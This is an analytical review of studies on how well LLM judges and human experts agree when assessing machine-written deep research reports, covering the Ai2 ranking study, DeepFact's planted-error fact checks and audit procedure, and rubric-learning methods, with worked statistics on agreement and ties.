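|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200, assigned at random | 20 that the raters placed within or near their field | 25 that the raters wrote on topics they knew intimately |
| Raters | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Task | Overall ranking | Separate criteria, then overall ranking | Separate criteria, then overall ranking |
| Pairs of reports | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Time for three reports | 45–50 minutes | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

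When judging separate criteria, raters first flagged irrelevant passages, then rated on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they had expected. Finally, they picked five to eight central claims and checked them against the evidence supplied with the report.

Two experts ranked every set of reports for the random questions, which would have taken more than 300 hours and cost about $10,000. They agreed on 55.0% of pairs. Reported agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie, but half credit could not raise it that far. In the other two settings, the numbers imply that only one expert judged each question, so agreement between experts cannot be measured.

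### Averages and single verdicts

Hwang and colleagues measured whether the judge and the experts rank the systems in the same order after averaging over many questions (system level), and whether they prefer the same report on a particular question (instance level). They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Tau was 0.40 at system level and 0.25 at instance level.

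| System | Experts' ranking | LLM judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (Ai2) | 1 | 1 |
| Small model (Ai2) | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The two rankings of the six systems agree on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs, which gives a tau of (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47, close to the reported 0.40. A random ordering would match the experts at least this well about 14% of the time, so the system-level result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Three of the four pairs ordered differently include Elicit. Without Elicit, the reported correlation rises to 0.70.

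On single pairs, the judge matched 51.6% of the experts' verdicts, almost as often as the experts matched each other. But it gave a different verdict on 38% of the pairs where both experts agreed, though a third expert might also have differed on some of these. Using another model as the judge made little difference, with agreement ranging from 51.5% to 57.1% across six runs with different models and settings.

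Average scores can agree even when verdicts on individual questions often differ, because errors on individual questions cancel out. Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, and an expert and a judge each prefer A's report on 60% of questions, independently of each other. They will prefer the same report on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But over 100 questions, each has about a 97% chance of choosing A more often than B, so both will name A as the better system about 95% of the time.

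A judge could rank the systems correctly without reading the reports if it recognised the systems and always voted for the one with the better record. System-level agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge can assess a report.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's average scores can closely match experts' averages even when the model often disagrees with the experts on pairs of reports. When the researchers simply told a model to score the reports, its average scores for four systems had a correlation of 0.989 with the experts' averages, but it agreed with the experts on only 59% of pairs. A much more elaborate method raised the correlation to 0.995 and pairwise agreement to 71%. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that combine text and images, a similar improvement in method raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.96 and pairwise agreement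 from 61% to 74%.

System-level agreement may be enough for choosing which product to buy, but a developer who uses a judge to pick the better of two drafts needs the judge to be right about individual reports.

### What an overall preference leaves out

Hwang and colleagues compared each of the judge's four scores with the experts' overall preferences, and then with the experts' direct ratings of the same quality. The table shows how often the judge and the experts agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the two were tied.

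| LLM judge's score | Near experts: overall preference | Near experts: direct rating | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

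The near experts' overall preference matched the judge's coverage score on 15 of 60 pairs, while their direct rating of coverage matched it on 35. Together, these results suggest that the score measures coverage to some extent, but that coverage didn't decide which report the near experts preferred. A developer who had only the overall preferences would conclude that the score was useless.

Ties probably exaggerate this contrast. Guessing among the three verdicts would match about a third of the time if all three were equally common, so 25% is oddly low. The judge may often have given two reports the same coverage score when the expert preferred one of them. The direct ratings had only five levels, so ties were probably common there too, and shared ties count as agreement.

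The version of Kendall's tau used here adjusts for ties. For near experts, it rises from 0.00 with overall preference to 0.49 with the direct rating of coverage, so ties alone do not explain their improvement. For deep experts, it rises only from 0.09 to 0.21, although their percentages improve just as much.

On the 600 pairs from random questions, overall preference matched the coverage score 47.3% of the time, far more often than in the two smaller settings. So 25% shouldn't be treated as typical, although overall preference is still a poor substitute for a rating of coverage.

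In all three settings, the average of the four scores matched the overall preferences better than any single score did. This makes sense if experts consider several qualities when they choose a report.

Direct ratings can also mislead if the expert and the judge examine different material. The experts had chosen which claims to check, and the judge had often checked different ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore asked 15 AI researchers to assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge on whether the citations fully supported the claim in 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge found full support and the researcher didn't. Overall, the judge found full support about 22 percentage points more often than the researchers did, which matters if readers treat its citation scores as absolute figures.

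A judge may match people more closely when each question is narrower. Huang and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a report covers one specific relation between two topics. Its verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.893. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving each possible verdict equal weight, and has a maximum of 1.

### Near and deep experts

The LLM judge's overall score matched near experts' preferences 65.0% of the time (tau = 0.50) and deep experts' preferences 57.3% of the time (tau = 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a generally informed researcher would assess a report, but can't yet reproduce the judgement of someone who knows the exact topic. They suggest, for example, that deep experts have more specific expectations about how much evidence a claim needs.

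This is plausible but thinly supported. The judge matched 39 of 60 preferences in one setting and 43 of 75 in the other. Even if every pair were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

The two groups also judged different questions. The deep experts included the mathematician, who hadn't taken part in the near-expert setting. The deep experts also rated reports from Falcon, a research system by FutureHouse, instead of Elicit, which the researchers couldn't access. Elicit had been the main source of disagreement with the judge, so removing it should have raised agreement. The raw figures therefore slightly understate how much lower agreement was with the deep experts, unless Falcon caused similar disagreement. A better test would have the person who wrote the question and a near expert rate the same reports.

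The results for the direct ratings are mixed. By percentage agreement, the judge matched deep experts better than near experts on relevance, worse on citation recall, and about equally well on the other two scores. By tau, it matched near experts better on all four.

The researchers then showed the experts 151 cases where the experts had disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's reasoning when available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near and deep experts both kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Near experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

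If experts give up most of their disputed verdicts when they see a counterargument, their first verdicts on relevance aren't a reliable standard for testing a judge. Switching doesn't prove that the judge was right, though, because a person who is unsure of a topic may accept any confident explanation. The 151 cases also came from the 20 reports with the most disagreement, so experts may be surer of their verdicts on other reports.

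### Different experts value different things

The researchers compared each expert's overall rankings with that expert's own ratings on separate criteria, and the patterns differed between experts. One expert's preferences most closely matched their ratings of relevance and coverage. Another's matched their ratings of relevance and whether citations fully supported the claims. Experts generally preferred reports with better citation scores, but a third expert did not. The experts' rankings also matched their ratings of background information, organisation and flow to different degrees.

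If one report covers more and another has better citations, two of these experts may therefore rank them differently, and no judge can agree with both. A single overall score has to weight the criteria somehow, and the benchmark's equal weights don't come from any of these experts.

It is uncertain how much the five experts differ, because each expert's pattern is based on at most 30 pairs from ten questions. Some apparent differences in taste may come from differences in the questions they received.

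The ranking of the systems also depends on only five raters. If they divided the work on random questions evenly, each supplied a fifth of the votes, and replacing one rater could have changed the order of closely matched systems. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the small panel may limit how far their findings apply to other experts.

Du and colleagues took the opposite approach and recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees, none of whom judged more than three questions. This prevents any one person's taste from dominating the result, but nobody rated enough reports to show what that person values, which the Ai2 study could at least begin to examine.

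### Agreement depends on the systems compared

Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement on the random questions for different subsets of systems. The experts, instructions and judge stayed the same.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's two systems | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Ai2's two systems and OpenAI | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
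| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| ScholarQA, OpenAI and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| ScholarQA and Perplexity | 73.1% | 83.7% |

A researcher could thus report that the judge agrees with experts 43% or 84% of the time, depending on which systems they included. The researchers explain that it is harder to choose between reports of similar quality. However, agreement among the experts was no lower for the similar systems than for all six, and rose only when the systems were clearly different. Each comparison of two systems involves only about 40 pairs, so the percentages are uncertain.

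In the last row, the judge agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other. This doesn't mean the judge is better than an expert at assessing reports. Suppose experts prefer ScholarQA to Perplexity 84% of the time, independently of one another and with no ties. Two experts would then agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs, and a judge that always chose ScholarQA would agree with them on 84%. These are almost exactly the reported figures.

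*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a research product, reports the same pattern. The average kappa was 0.59 between an LLM judge and an expert, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The evaluators attribute the higher figure partly to disagreement among the experts, and describe it as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

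### Why published agreement figures can't be ranked

Hwang and colleagues collected agreement figures from other benchmarks that used pairwise preferences. The highest come from *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho, Ning and colleagues, 2025) and *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They also included *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) and the OpenScholar study, whose raters compared machine answers with human ones. Compared with these figures, the Ai2 experts could look unusually unreliable.

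| Study | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.6% | Pairs from six systems, ties allowed |
| Asai and colleagues | 68% | 50% | Machine answers against human answers |
| Du and colleagues | 68.4% | 71.3% | Pairs from four systems, judge against the experts' average |
| Fan and colleagues | – | 61.1% | Exact matches between rankings of three reports |
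| Yifei and colleagues | 84% | 75% | Pairs from two systems, judge against the most common verdict |
| Coelho and colleagues | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 | Pairs from seven systems, no ties |

Kappa and percentage agreement are on different scales. If each side wins half the time, a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to about 93% agreement. Coelho and colleagues also made agreement easier to reach by not allowing ties and by comparing systems of very different quality. Two of their seven systems weren't built to write long reports. An LLM judge gave one of these an average of 9 out of 100 for clarity, compared with 90 for Perplexity's system, and most people would agree on which of the two wrote better reports. All seven raters co-wrote the paper, so they may have shared ideas about what makes a good report.

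The 0.72 in the table is for coverage alone. Agreement between the judge's scores and the raters' single overall preference was higher for clarity, insight and citations, at 0.84 to 0.89. The difference in systems can explain this high agreement, despite the Ai2 finding that overall preference is a poor guide to separate qualities. If one report is much worse in every way, an overall preference will match any sensible score.

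Yifei and colleagues compared answers from two systems. They treated the most common verdict among several raters as correct and gave the judge partial credit when it declared a tie. The most common verdict is less erratic than one expert's. Du and colleagues similarly compared their judge with the average of three experts' scores, which helps explain how the judge could agree with the experts more often than they agreed with each other.

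The 61.1% that Fan and colleagues report is better than it looks, because it seems to require the judge to put all three reports in the same order as the experts. Guessing would achieve this only one time in six. If the judge's other rankings were random wrong orders, it would agree with the experts on about 77% of individual pairs. However, the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit experts' scores for reports on the same 120 questions, so its agreement on new questions might be lower.

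Researchers can make agreement figures more informative by choosing pairs deliberately. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* balanced its pairs by score so that trivial comparisons wouldn't dominate, and reports 69.8% agreement between experts. Publishing agreement for each pairing of systems, along with the number of ties, would also help.

### The cost of a common format

Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all reports to one format partly explains why the experts ranked Elicit fifth while the judge ranked it second. In the separate citation check, raters often said Elicit's claims were confusing.

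The subset figures show that the experts largely shared this reaction. Elicit appears in a third of all pairings. If every pairing was equally common, the judge must have agreed with the experts on only about 37% of the pairs that included Elicit and 59% of the others. The experts agreed with each other on about 51% of the Elicit pairs, close to their 57% on the rest. Their low opinion of Elicit was therefore fairly consistent, which fits a visible fault in the reports better than random confusion.

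The reformatting may not have caused the problem, however. Bragg and colleagues attribute Elicit's high score to its citation scores, which make up half the total. The judge may have rewarded citations more than the experts did, or accepted citations that they would have rejected. When the researchers excluded Elicit from the citation check, agreement on whether claims were fully supported rose from 69% to 75%. Showing the experts both the original and converted versions of Elicit's reports would reveal how much the format mattered.

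Some researchers alter reports less. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, removed system names and any metadata that could identify a system. This avoids damaging a report's layout but does less to hide its style. Raters also saw each pair of systems in both orders. Du and colleagues standardised some systems' citations by moving the markers to the ends of sentences and adding one reference list, though they did this to make automatic checking easier.

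*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) instead includes a set of reports that keeps the original tables, figures and layout, so that raters can judge how well the text and visual elements work together. If a table makes a comparison easier to understand, removing it makes the report worse for readers. Putting reports in a common format helps raters compare their content, but the resulting ratings can't show which finished report people would rather use.

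## DeepFact: how accurately experts check facts

Two of the Ai2 experts often disagreed, but even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right. To measure accuracy, in March 2026 Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University took claims they already knew to be true or false and hid them among sentences from deep research reports. (*DRBench Pro* is by a different group, whose lead author is also called Huang.) In *DeepFact*, they report that specialists asked to check all the sentences judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After reviewing objections from AI systems, the same specialists reached 90.9%. The 60.8% is harder to interpret than it looks, because most of the hidden claims were false.

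### Favourable conditions for the experts

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published as first author and reviewed papers in their field. They preferred students to professors because professors had paid less attention to fine details in early trials. The trials also showed that expertise can be narrow. A student who studied how to train language models through trial and error was slower and less accurate when checking a report on how such models retrieve documents.

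Each expert wrote six research questions about topics they had published on. Three systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote two reports each. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports in five fields, from control theory to public health, which suggests there were only five experts.

A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favouring those central to the report's argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts labelled each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, judging it against the research literature as a whole and not just the source it cited. One failing part was enough to fail the whole sentence. The experts earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that they had to pass a hidden test to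 receive full pay.

These experts had much better conditions than most raters. They knew the topics, judged one sentence at a time and had a reason to be careful. The whole project took just over 400 hours of expert work, and the first round took 65.5% of the time spent on the test set. That allows at most about 25 minutes per claim, even if all 400 hours went to the test set, while OpenScholar's raters spent five minutes comparing two whole answers.

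### The hidden claims

About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, which the researchers call "micro-golds". The test set had 143 of them, 120 with a planted error and 23 that were supported.

The researchers planted each error by altering a real sentence from a report, based on mistakes they had seen research systems make. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped the papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in how well people understood a foreign language to the primary factor.

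With an altered sentence, researchers only have to confirm that the alteration made it wrong. If they relied on one expert to say which claims were true, using those verdicts to measure experts' accuracy would be circular.

For the supported claims, the researchers chose narrow, cited statements, such as a specific statistic. A language model, and then a person, checked that the source supported each statement.

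### What 60.8% means

The experts scored 87 out of 143 (61%) on the hidden claims. An expert who rejected every hidden claim without reading it would have scored 120 (84%).

This comparison assumes that the researchers scored the experts on two labels, supported and unsupported. They say they merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported" when scoring automatic checkers, but don't say explicitly that they did the same for the experts. They very likely did, since they built the hidden claims as either supported or unsupported. If they used three labels instead, an expert who called a planted error inconclusive may have been marked wrong despite noticing a problem, and the experts did better than the figure suggests.

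With two labels, the experts made 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the hidden claims were supported, so at least 33 of the mistakes were planted errors that the experts accepted. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. The share is probably nearer 47%, because the supported claims were narrow and cited, so an expert who opened the source should have approved most of them.

The experts' mistakes were thus mainly in accepting false claims, so excessive suspicion can't be the main explanation for their low score. This doesn't prove that experts are too trusting in general, because the hidden set contained few true claims for them to reject. Someone guessing at random would also have accepted more false claims than they rejected true ones.

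The experts' 39% error rate also can't be applied to the claims in an ordinary report. Leaving out the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported according to the final labels. The table shows three ways the experts could have reached 87 correct verdicts, and the accuracy each would give if 27% of claims were unsupported and as hard to judge as the hidden ones.

| Supported claims approved | Planted errors caught | Accuracy if 27% are unsupported |
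|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 87% |
| 18 of 23 | 69 of 120 (58%) | 73% |
| 14 of 23 | 73 of 120 (61%) | 61% |

In the first row, the experts look very accurate on ordinary reports but miss almost half of the errors. For a reader deciding whether a checked report is safe to use, the missed errors matter more than overall accuracy. The researchers could show which row is closest to the truth by publishing the experts' scores on the two kinds of claim separately.

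The experts were also confident in their verdicts, so asking raters how sure they are might not reveal their errors. The 60.8% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 points if the verdicts were independent, but the true margin is wider because five people supplied them all.

### How a disputed label changes

Huang and colleagues responded to the low score with a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI system can challenge an expert's label, and an expert decides the dispute before anyone scores the system. For example, a report on HIV prevention includes the claim that the PILLAR trial in 2024 found that 75% of American participants preferred an injected drug to daily pills. Suppose an expert had first marked this claim as supported.

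1. The AI system reads the report, searches for relevant documents and reaches its own verdict, which is that the claim is contradicted.
2. Because its verdict differs from the current label, it submits a written argument with evidence. It might point out that the press release cited in the report doesn't mention the trial or the 75% figure.
3. The expert compares this argument with the reasons for the existing label.
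4. If the expert finds the new argument stronger, the label changes to "contradictory" and the new reasons replace the old ones. Otherwise the label stays.
5. The researchers score the AI system against the revised labels.

This sentence ended up with the label "Contradictory". The recorded explanation is that the press release doesn't give the figure, and that the trial was due to finish in December 2025 and so couldn't have produced final results in 2024. Neither reason fully justifies the label. A source can omit a figure without contradicting it, and researchers can publish interim results before a trial ends. "Inconclusive" would have been safer on this evidence. The choice makes no difference when the two labels are merged, but it shows that an audited label can rest on a weak argument.

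Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* argues that auditing is easier than labelling because an expert working alone has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two existing cases.

The experts went through three rounds of auditing after their first attempt, each time with a stronger AI system.

| Round | AI system | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
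|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the first audit, which used the weakest system. The three audits together took about half as long as the original labelling. In the version of the paper published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better auditors than one-shot labellers.

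With a final accuracy of 90.9%, the experts still misjudged 13 hidden claims. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored only 7 points lower, though that strategy would have done badly on the rest of the test set, where most claims were supported.

DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built, scored 83.4% on the final test set when run on GPT-4.1. The best earlier research agent they tested scored 69.1%. This lead may be somewhat inflated, because the labels were revised partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's own arguments in two of the three audits. A persuasive but wrong challenge from DeepFact-Eval could make a correct label wrong and raise the system's score. The researchers recognise that repeated updates can tailor a benchmark to one system, and plan to have experts audit it again whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed.

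### Whether experts deferred to the AI

The experts' accuracy could have risen without any good judgement on their part, because accepting every challenge from a fairly accurate AI system would have raised it to match the system's.

The researchers tried to discourage this. They didn't tell the experts how good each system was, and warned them that both the system's verdicts and their own contained mistakes. They also published a breakdown of what happened when experts and AI disagreed on the hidden claims. Its percentages match the first audit, and convert to these counts:

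| | Expert accepted the challenge | Expert kept the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, expert's label wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| AI wrong, expert's label right | 4 | 19 | 23 |

The experts accepted 80% of the correct challenges but only 17% of the wrong ones, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. They scored 80.4%. If they had accepted every challenge, they would have scored 72.7%, the AI system's own accuracy. The experts and the AI together did better than either did alone.

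Because there were only 23 wrong challenges, the true rate at which experts accept them could be from about 7% to 37%. The breakdown also doesn't cover the later audits, when the experts faced stronger systems. Those systems' mistakes may have been more convincing, and the experts may have become more willing to accept what they were told. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out greater deference, because deferring to a better system also raises accuracy.

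The researchers also calculated how accurate the labels would have been if a label could change only when both the expert and an AI auditor accepted the challenge. This rule would have raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The small effect suggests that experts did not often accept bad arguments that an AI auditor would have rejected, but both may have accepted some of the same bad arguments.

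Auditing can't correct mistakes that the expert and the AI share, because without a dispute nobody has a reason to look again. On 16 hidden claims, both were wrong in the first round, and all 16 labels stayed wrong until at least the next audit.

The study also lacks a comparison group of experts who rechecked their work without AI. Some of the improvement may have come from experts checking the same claims a second time, when they knew the reports better. Giving one group a list of the disputed claims without the AI's arguments would show how much the arguments contributed.

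### Planted errors and natural errors

The hidden claims measure how well experts find planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Anyone who opens the source can catch an altered number, but an invented finding may have no source to open. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately made their alterations subtle, while some natural errors are obvious to a specialist.

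Huang and colleagues based the planted errors on real ones to reduce this problem. About a month after the audits, they asked the experts to review the hidden claims again, this time telling them how the claims had been made. The experts confirmed 142 of the 143 answers (99.3%). This is good evidence that the answer key is right, but it doesn't show that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

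*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, lists the same doubt as its most important limitation. The mix of error types may differ from that of real errors, and the AI reviewers had particular trouble with errors of omission. Omissions are hard to plant by altering one sentence, so the DeepFact experts probably faced few of them.

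A side test provides some evidence on natural errors. The researchers took 200 sentences from *ExpertQA*, half of which the original experts had labelled definitely correct and half definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of these labels. The researchers considered 14 of those 90 sentences, such as advice to narrow down a question, impossible to check. They gave 30 of the other 76 to new experts, who saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict. The new experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

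If the other disputed sentences followed the same pattern, about 71 of the 200 original labels would be wrong. This suggests that experts often misjudge natural claims too, even when they say they are certain. However, the new experts could use language models in their research, which may have led them to make the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. The sample also contained far more supposedly incorrect sentences than ordinary answers do, so the error rate doesn't apply to *ExpertQA* as a whole.

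Some apparent errors come from how factuality is defined. One report called a method of scheduling construction work the most promising for unpredictable conditions. The experts' final label was "inconclusive", which counted as unsupported, because recent surveys praised the method but did not establish that it was best. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule for news answers. Its fact-checkers call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and count ambiguous or disputed claims as true. Under that rule, the scheduling claim could count as true on the same evidence.

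### One vote on a whole answer

MindSearch's experts gave one factuality vote on three complete answers, apparently without checking them. The DeepFact experts, who checked each sentence in their own speciality, missed at least a quarter of the planted errors and perhaps almost half. Raters who vote on a whole answer also have to notice which sentences need checking, so they will probably miss more errors.

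Experts also let errors through in experiments on peer review, where they too read a whole text. In one study described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers, and reviewers for the journal *BMJ* found about three or fewer on average. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one. In an earlier experiment, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that a made-up paper's results failed to support its conclusions. These errors were mostly faults of method, so the rates aren't directly comparable with DeepFact's.

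Missed errors make comparisons less reliable even when raters treat both answers alike. Suppose answer A contains two errors, answer B contains four, and a rater catches each error with a probability of 55% and raises no false alarms. The rater will find more errors in B 69% of the time, the same number in both 22% of the time, and more in A 9% of the time. If the rater breaks ties by guessing, they will prefer A about 80% of the time. If B had only three errors, that share would fall to about 67%.

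Random misses of this kind mostly cancel out over many questions, but systematic ones don't. If one system's errors are usually plausible and well cited, like MindSearch's claim about LunaGrid, most raters may overlook them, and the majority verdict of five raters will then be no more accurate than one rater's. Longer answers can also put a system at a disadvantage, because they give raters who sometimes doubt true statements more to doubt.

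A factuality vote can therefore show which answer seemed more accurate to the raters, but not how many errors either answer contained. WebGPT's raters instead judged whether the citations supported the claims. To measure accuracy, researchers could have experts check a sample of individual claims that includes some planted errors, and report how many of the planted errors the experts caught.

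## Turning expert judgements into checklists and automatic judges

The DeepFact project took just over 400 hours of expert work, and its test set covers 15 reports. The experts' verdicts apply only to those reports, so experts would have to start again when a company releases a new system. Researchers therefore try to store expert judgement in a form they can apply to new reports. Some collect many preferences and build an automatic judge to reproduce them. Others have people write a checklist for each question and use a language model to check which items a report satisfies. Either method can take thousands of hours to set up, but judging each new report then takes far less work.

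### Three votes on each of 5,651 pairs

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of reports from sixteen experts with at least a master's degree. Three experts judged each pair. They saw the two reports side by side in random order, without the systems' names, and had to pick one. At the recommended 10–15 minutes per pair, the judging would have taken 2,800 to 4,200 hours in total.

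The experts considered how well each report addressed the request and how useful, complete and coherent it was. When these qualities conflicted, the guidelines prioritized them in that order. Factual accuracy wasn't one of the four, though the guidelines asked experts to check that citations supported the text. Reviewers had also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. A judge trained on these votes therefore has few chances to learn how much an error should count against a report.

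Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Because the order was random, each position should win about half the time, which gives a chance agreement of 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%:

kappa = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The other 42% of labels were decided by a 2–1 vote, but the final label records only the majority's choice.

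Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues explain that legal questions are easier to verify, while the arts are more a matter of taste. With chance agreement at 50%, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of 75% and 67%, a difference of only about 8 percentage points.

The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices hard and tended to lower agreement. They also admitted only experts who matched the researchers' own verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and retrained anyone who later fell below that level on hidden check pairs. A less carefully trained group might have agreed less often.

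### From votes to an automatic judge

Lv and colleagues used the votes to train a language model to write rubrics. For each question in the training data:

1. The model reads the question, but not the reports, and writes a set of criteria with weights.
2. An LLM judge scores both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion.
3. A weighted average gives each report a total.
4. The model earns a reward if the experts' preferred report has the higher total, and a penalty otherwise.

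The model also earned a reward when another LLM judge rated its criteria highly. The researchers then tested several methods on about 570 pairs held back from training.

| Method | Matches the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people, the same for every question | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 asked directly which report is better | 59.9% |
| Criteria written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% |
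| Criteria written by the trained model | 65.7% |

The general criteria did no better than chance. These pairs contained only fairly good reports, so the criteria may still separate good reports from bad ones. The trained model did best, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 70%.

The researchers also used the trained model's criteria to train a system that writes reports. It scored 49.3 on *DeepResearch Bench*, compared with 43.4 when they used GPT-5's criteria. An LLM judge gave these scores, so they don't show that experts would prefer the new reports.

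### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues describe the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. They conclude that their model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap, and that ambiguous pairs cause most of its remaining errors. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the model was compared with the majority of three experts and the 71.4% is agreement between one expert and another.

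How much steadier a majority is than a single vote depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, as two invented cases show:

| | Every pair equally clear | Some pairs obvious, the rest toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an expert picks the more popular report | 83% on every pair | 100% on 43% of pairs, 50% on the others |
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| All three experts agree | 57% | 57% |
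| Best possible match with the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

In the first case, a judge that always picked the more popular report would match the majority 92% of the time, far above the supposed ceiling, and only about 8 points of the trained model's 34% error would be unavoidable. In the second case, the ceiling is 71%, and about 29 of the 34 points would be unavoidable. With only three votes per pair, the experts' votes fit both cases equally well. Asking ten more experts about some of the pairs would help show which case is right, because toss-ups would split about evenly, while pairs of the first kind would typically split 8–2.

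The evaluator in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* exceeded the supposed ceiling. It matched the majority of three experts on 73.5% of pairs, while the experts' agreement with each other was 69.8%. If the 69.8% is agreement between two experts and there were no ties, a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three between 70% and 76% of the time, depending on which of the two cases is closer to the truth. The evaluator therefore did about as well as one more expert would have. The same calculation gives 71% to 78% on Lv and colleagues' pairs, so their model probably falls short of an expert.

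*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the effect of majority voting by comparing language models with three people who had labelled the same texts. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.08 higher on average when the researchers compared each model with the majority label instead of with each person. They warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, since a majority can outvote a defensible minority reading.

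The rate at which annotators agree sets an upper limit on their own accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that each question has a true answer and that annotators tend to be right on the same questions. If each annotator is right with probability a, two of them are both right at least a² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so a² can't exceed the agreement rate. With 71.4% agreement, the average annotator can be right at most about 85% of the time, though a model could be right more often. The argument suits factual questions better than preferences, because there may be no true answer to which of two reports is preferable.

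### One reviewer's preferences on five criteria

Wu and colleagues used human preferences only to test their judge, not to train it. In *CompareDR* (November 2026), a single reviewer provided all the preferences by comparing 80 pairs of anonymised reports.

| | Judge matches the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | 86.3% |
| Reasoning | 78.8% |
| Synthesis | 72.5% |
| Readability | 67.5% |
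| Responsiveness to the request | 65.0% |
| Evidence | 58.8% |

The judge and the reviewer agreed least on evidence, the criterion closest to factuality. Either could be responsible for the mismatch. The judge looked up sources for some important claims, while the reviewer may have relied on the reports alone. The DeepFact experts missed many errors even when they checked.

The judge also missed all seven pairs that the reviewer called a tie overall, which account for most of its 11 mismatches. Its full method checks each report separately, compares the two in both orders and searches for evidence. When the researchers simply showed the same language model both reports, it matched 67 of the 80 preferences, only two fewer than with the full method.

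There was only one reviewer, so these figures can't be compared with how often people agree with each other. We also can't conclude from the 86.3% that this judge is better than Lv and colleagues' model, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included pairs with large differences in quality.

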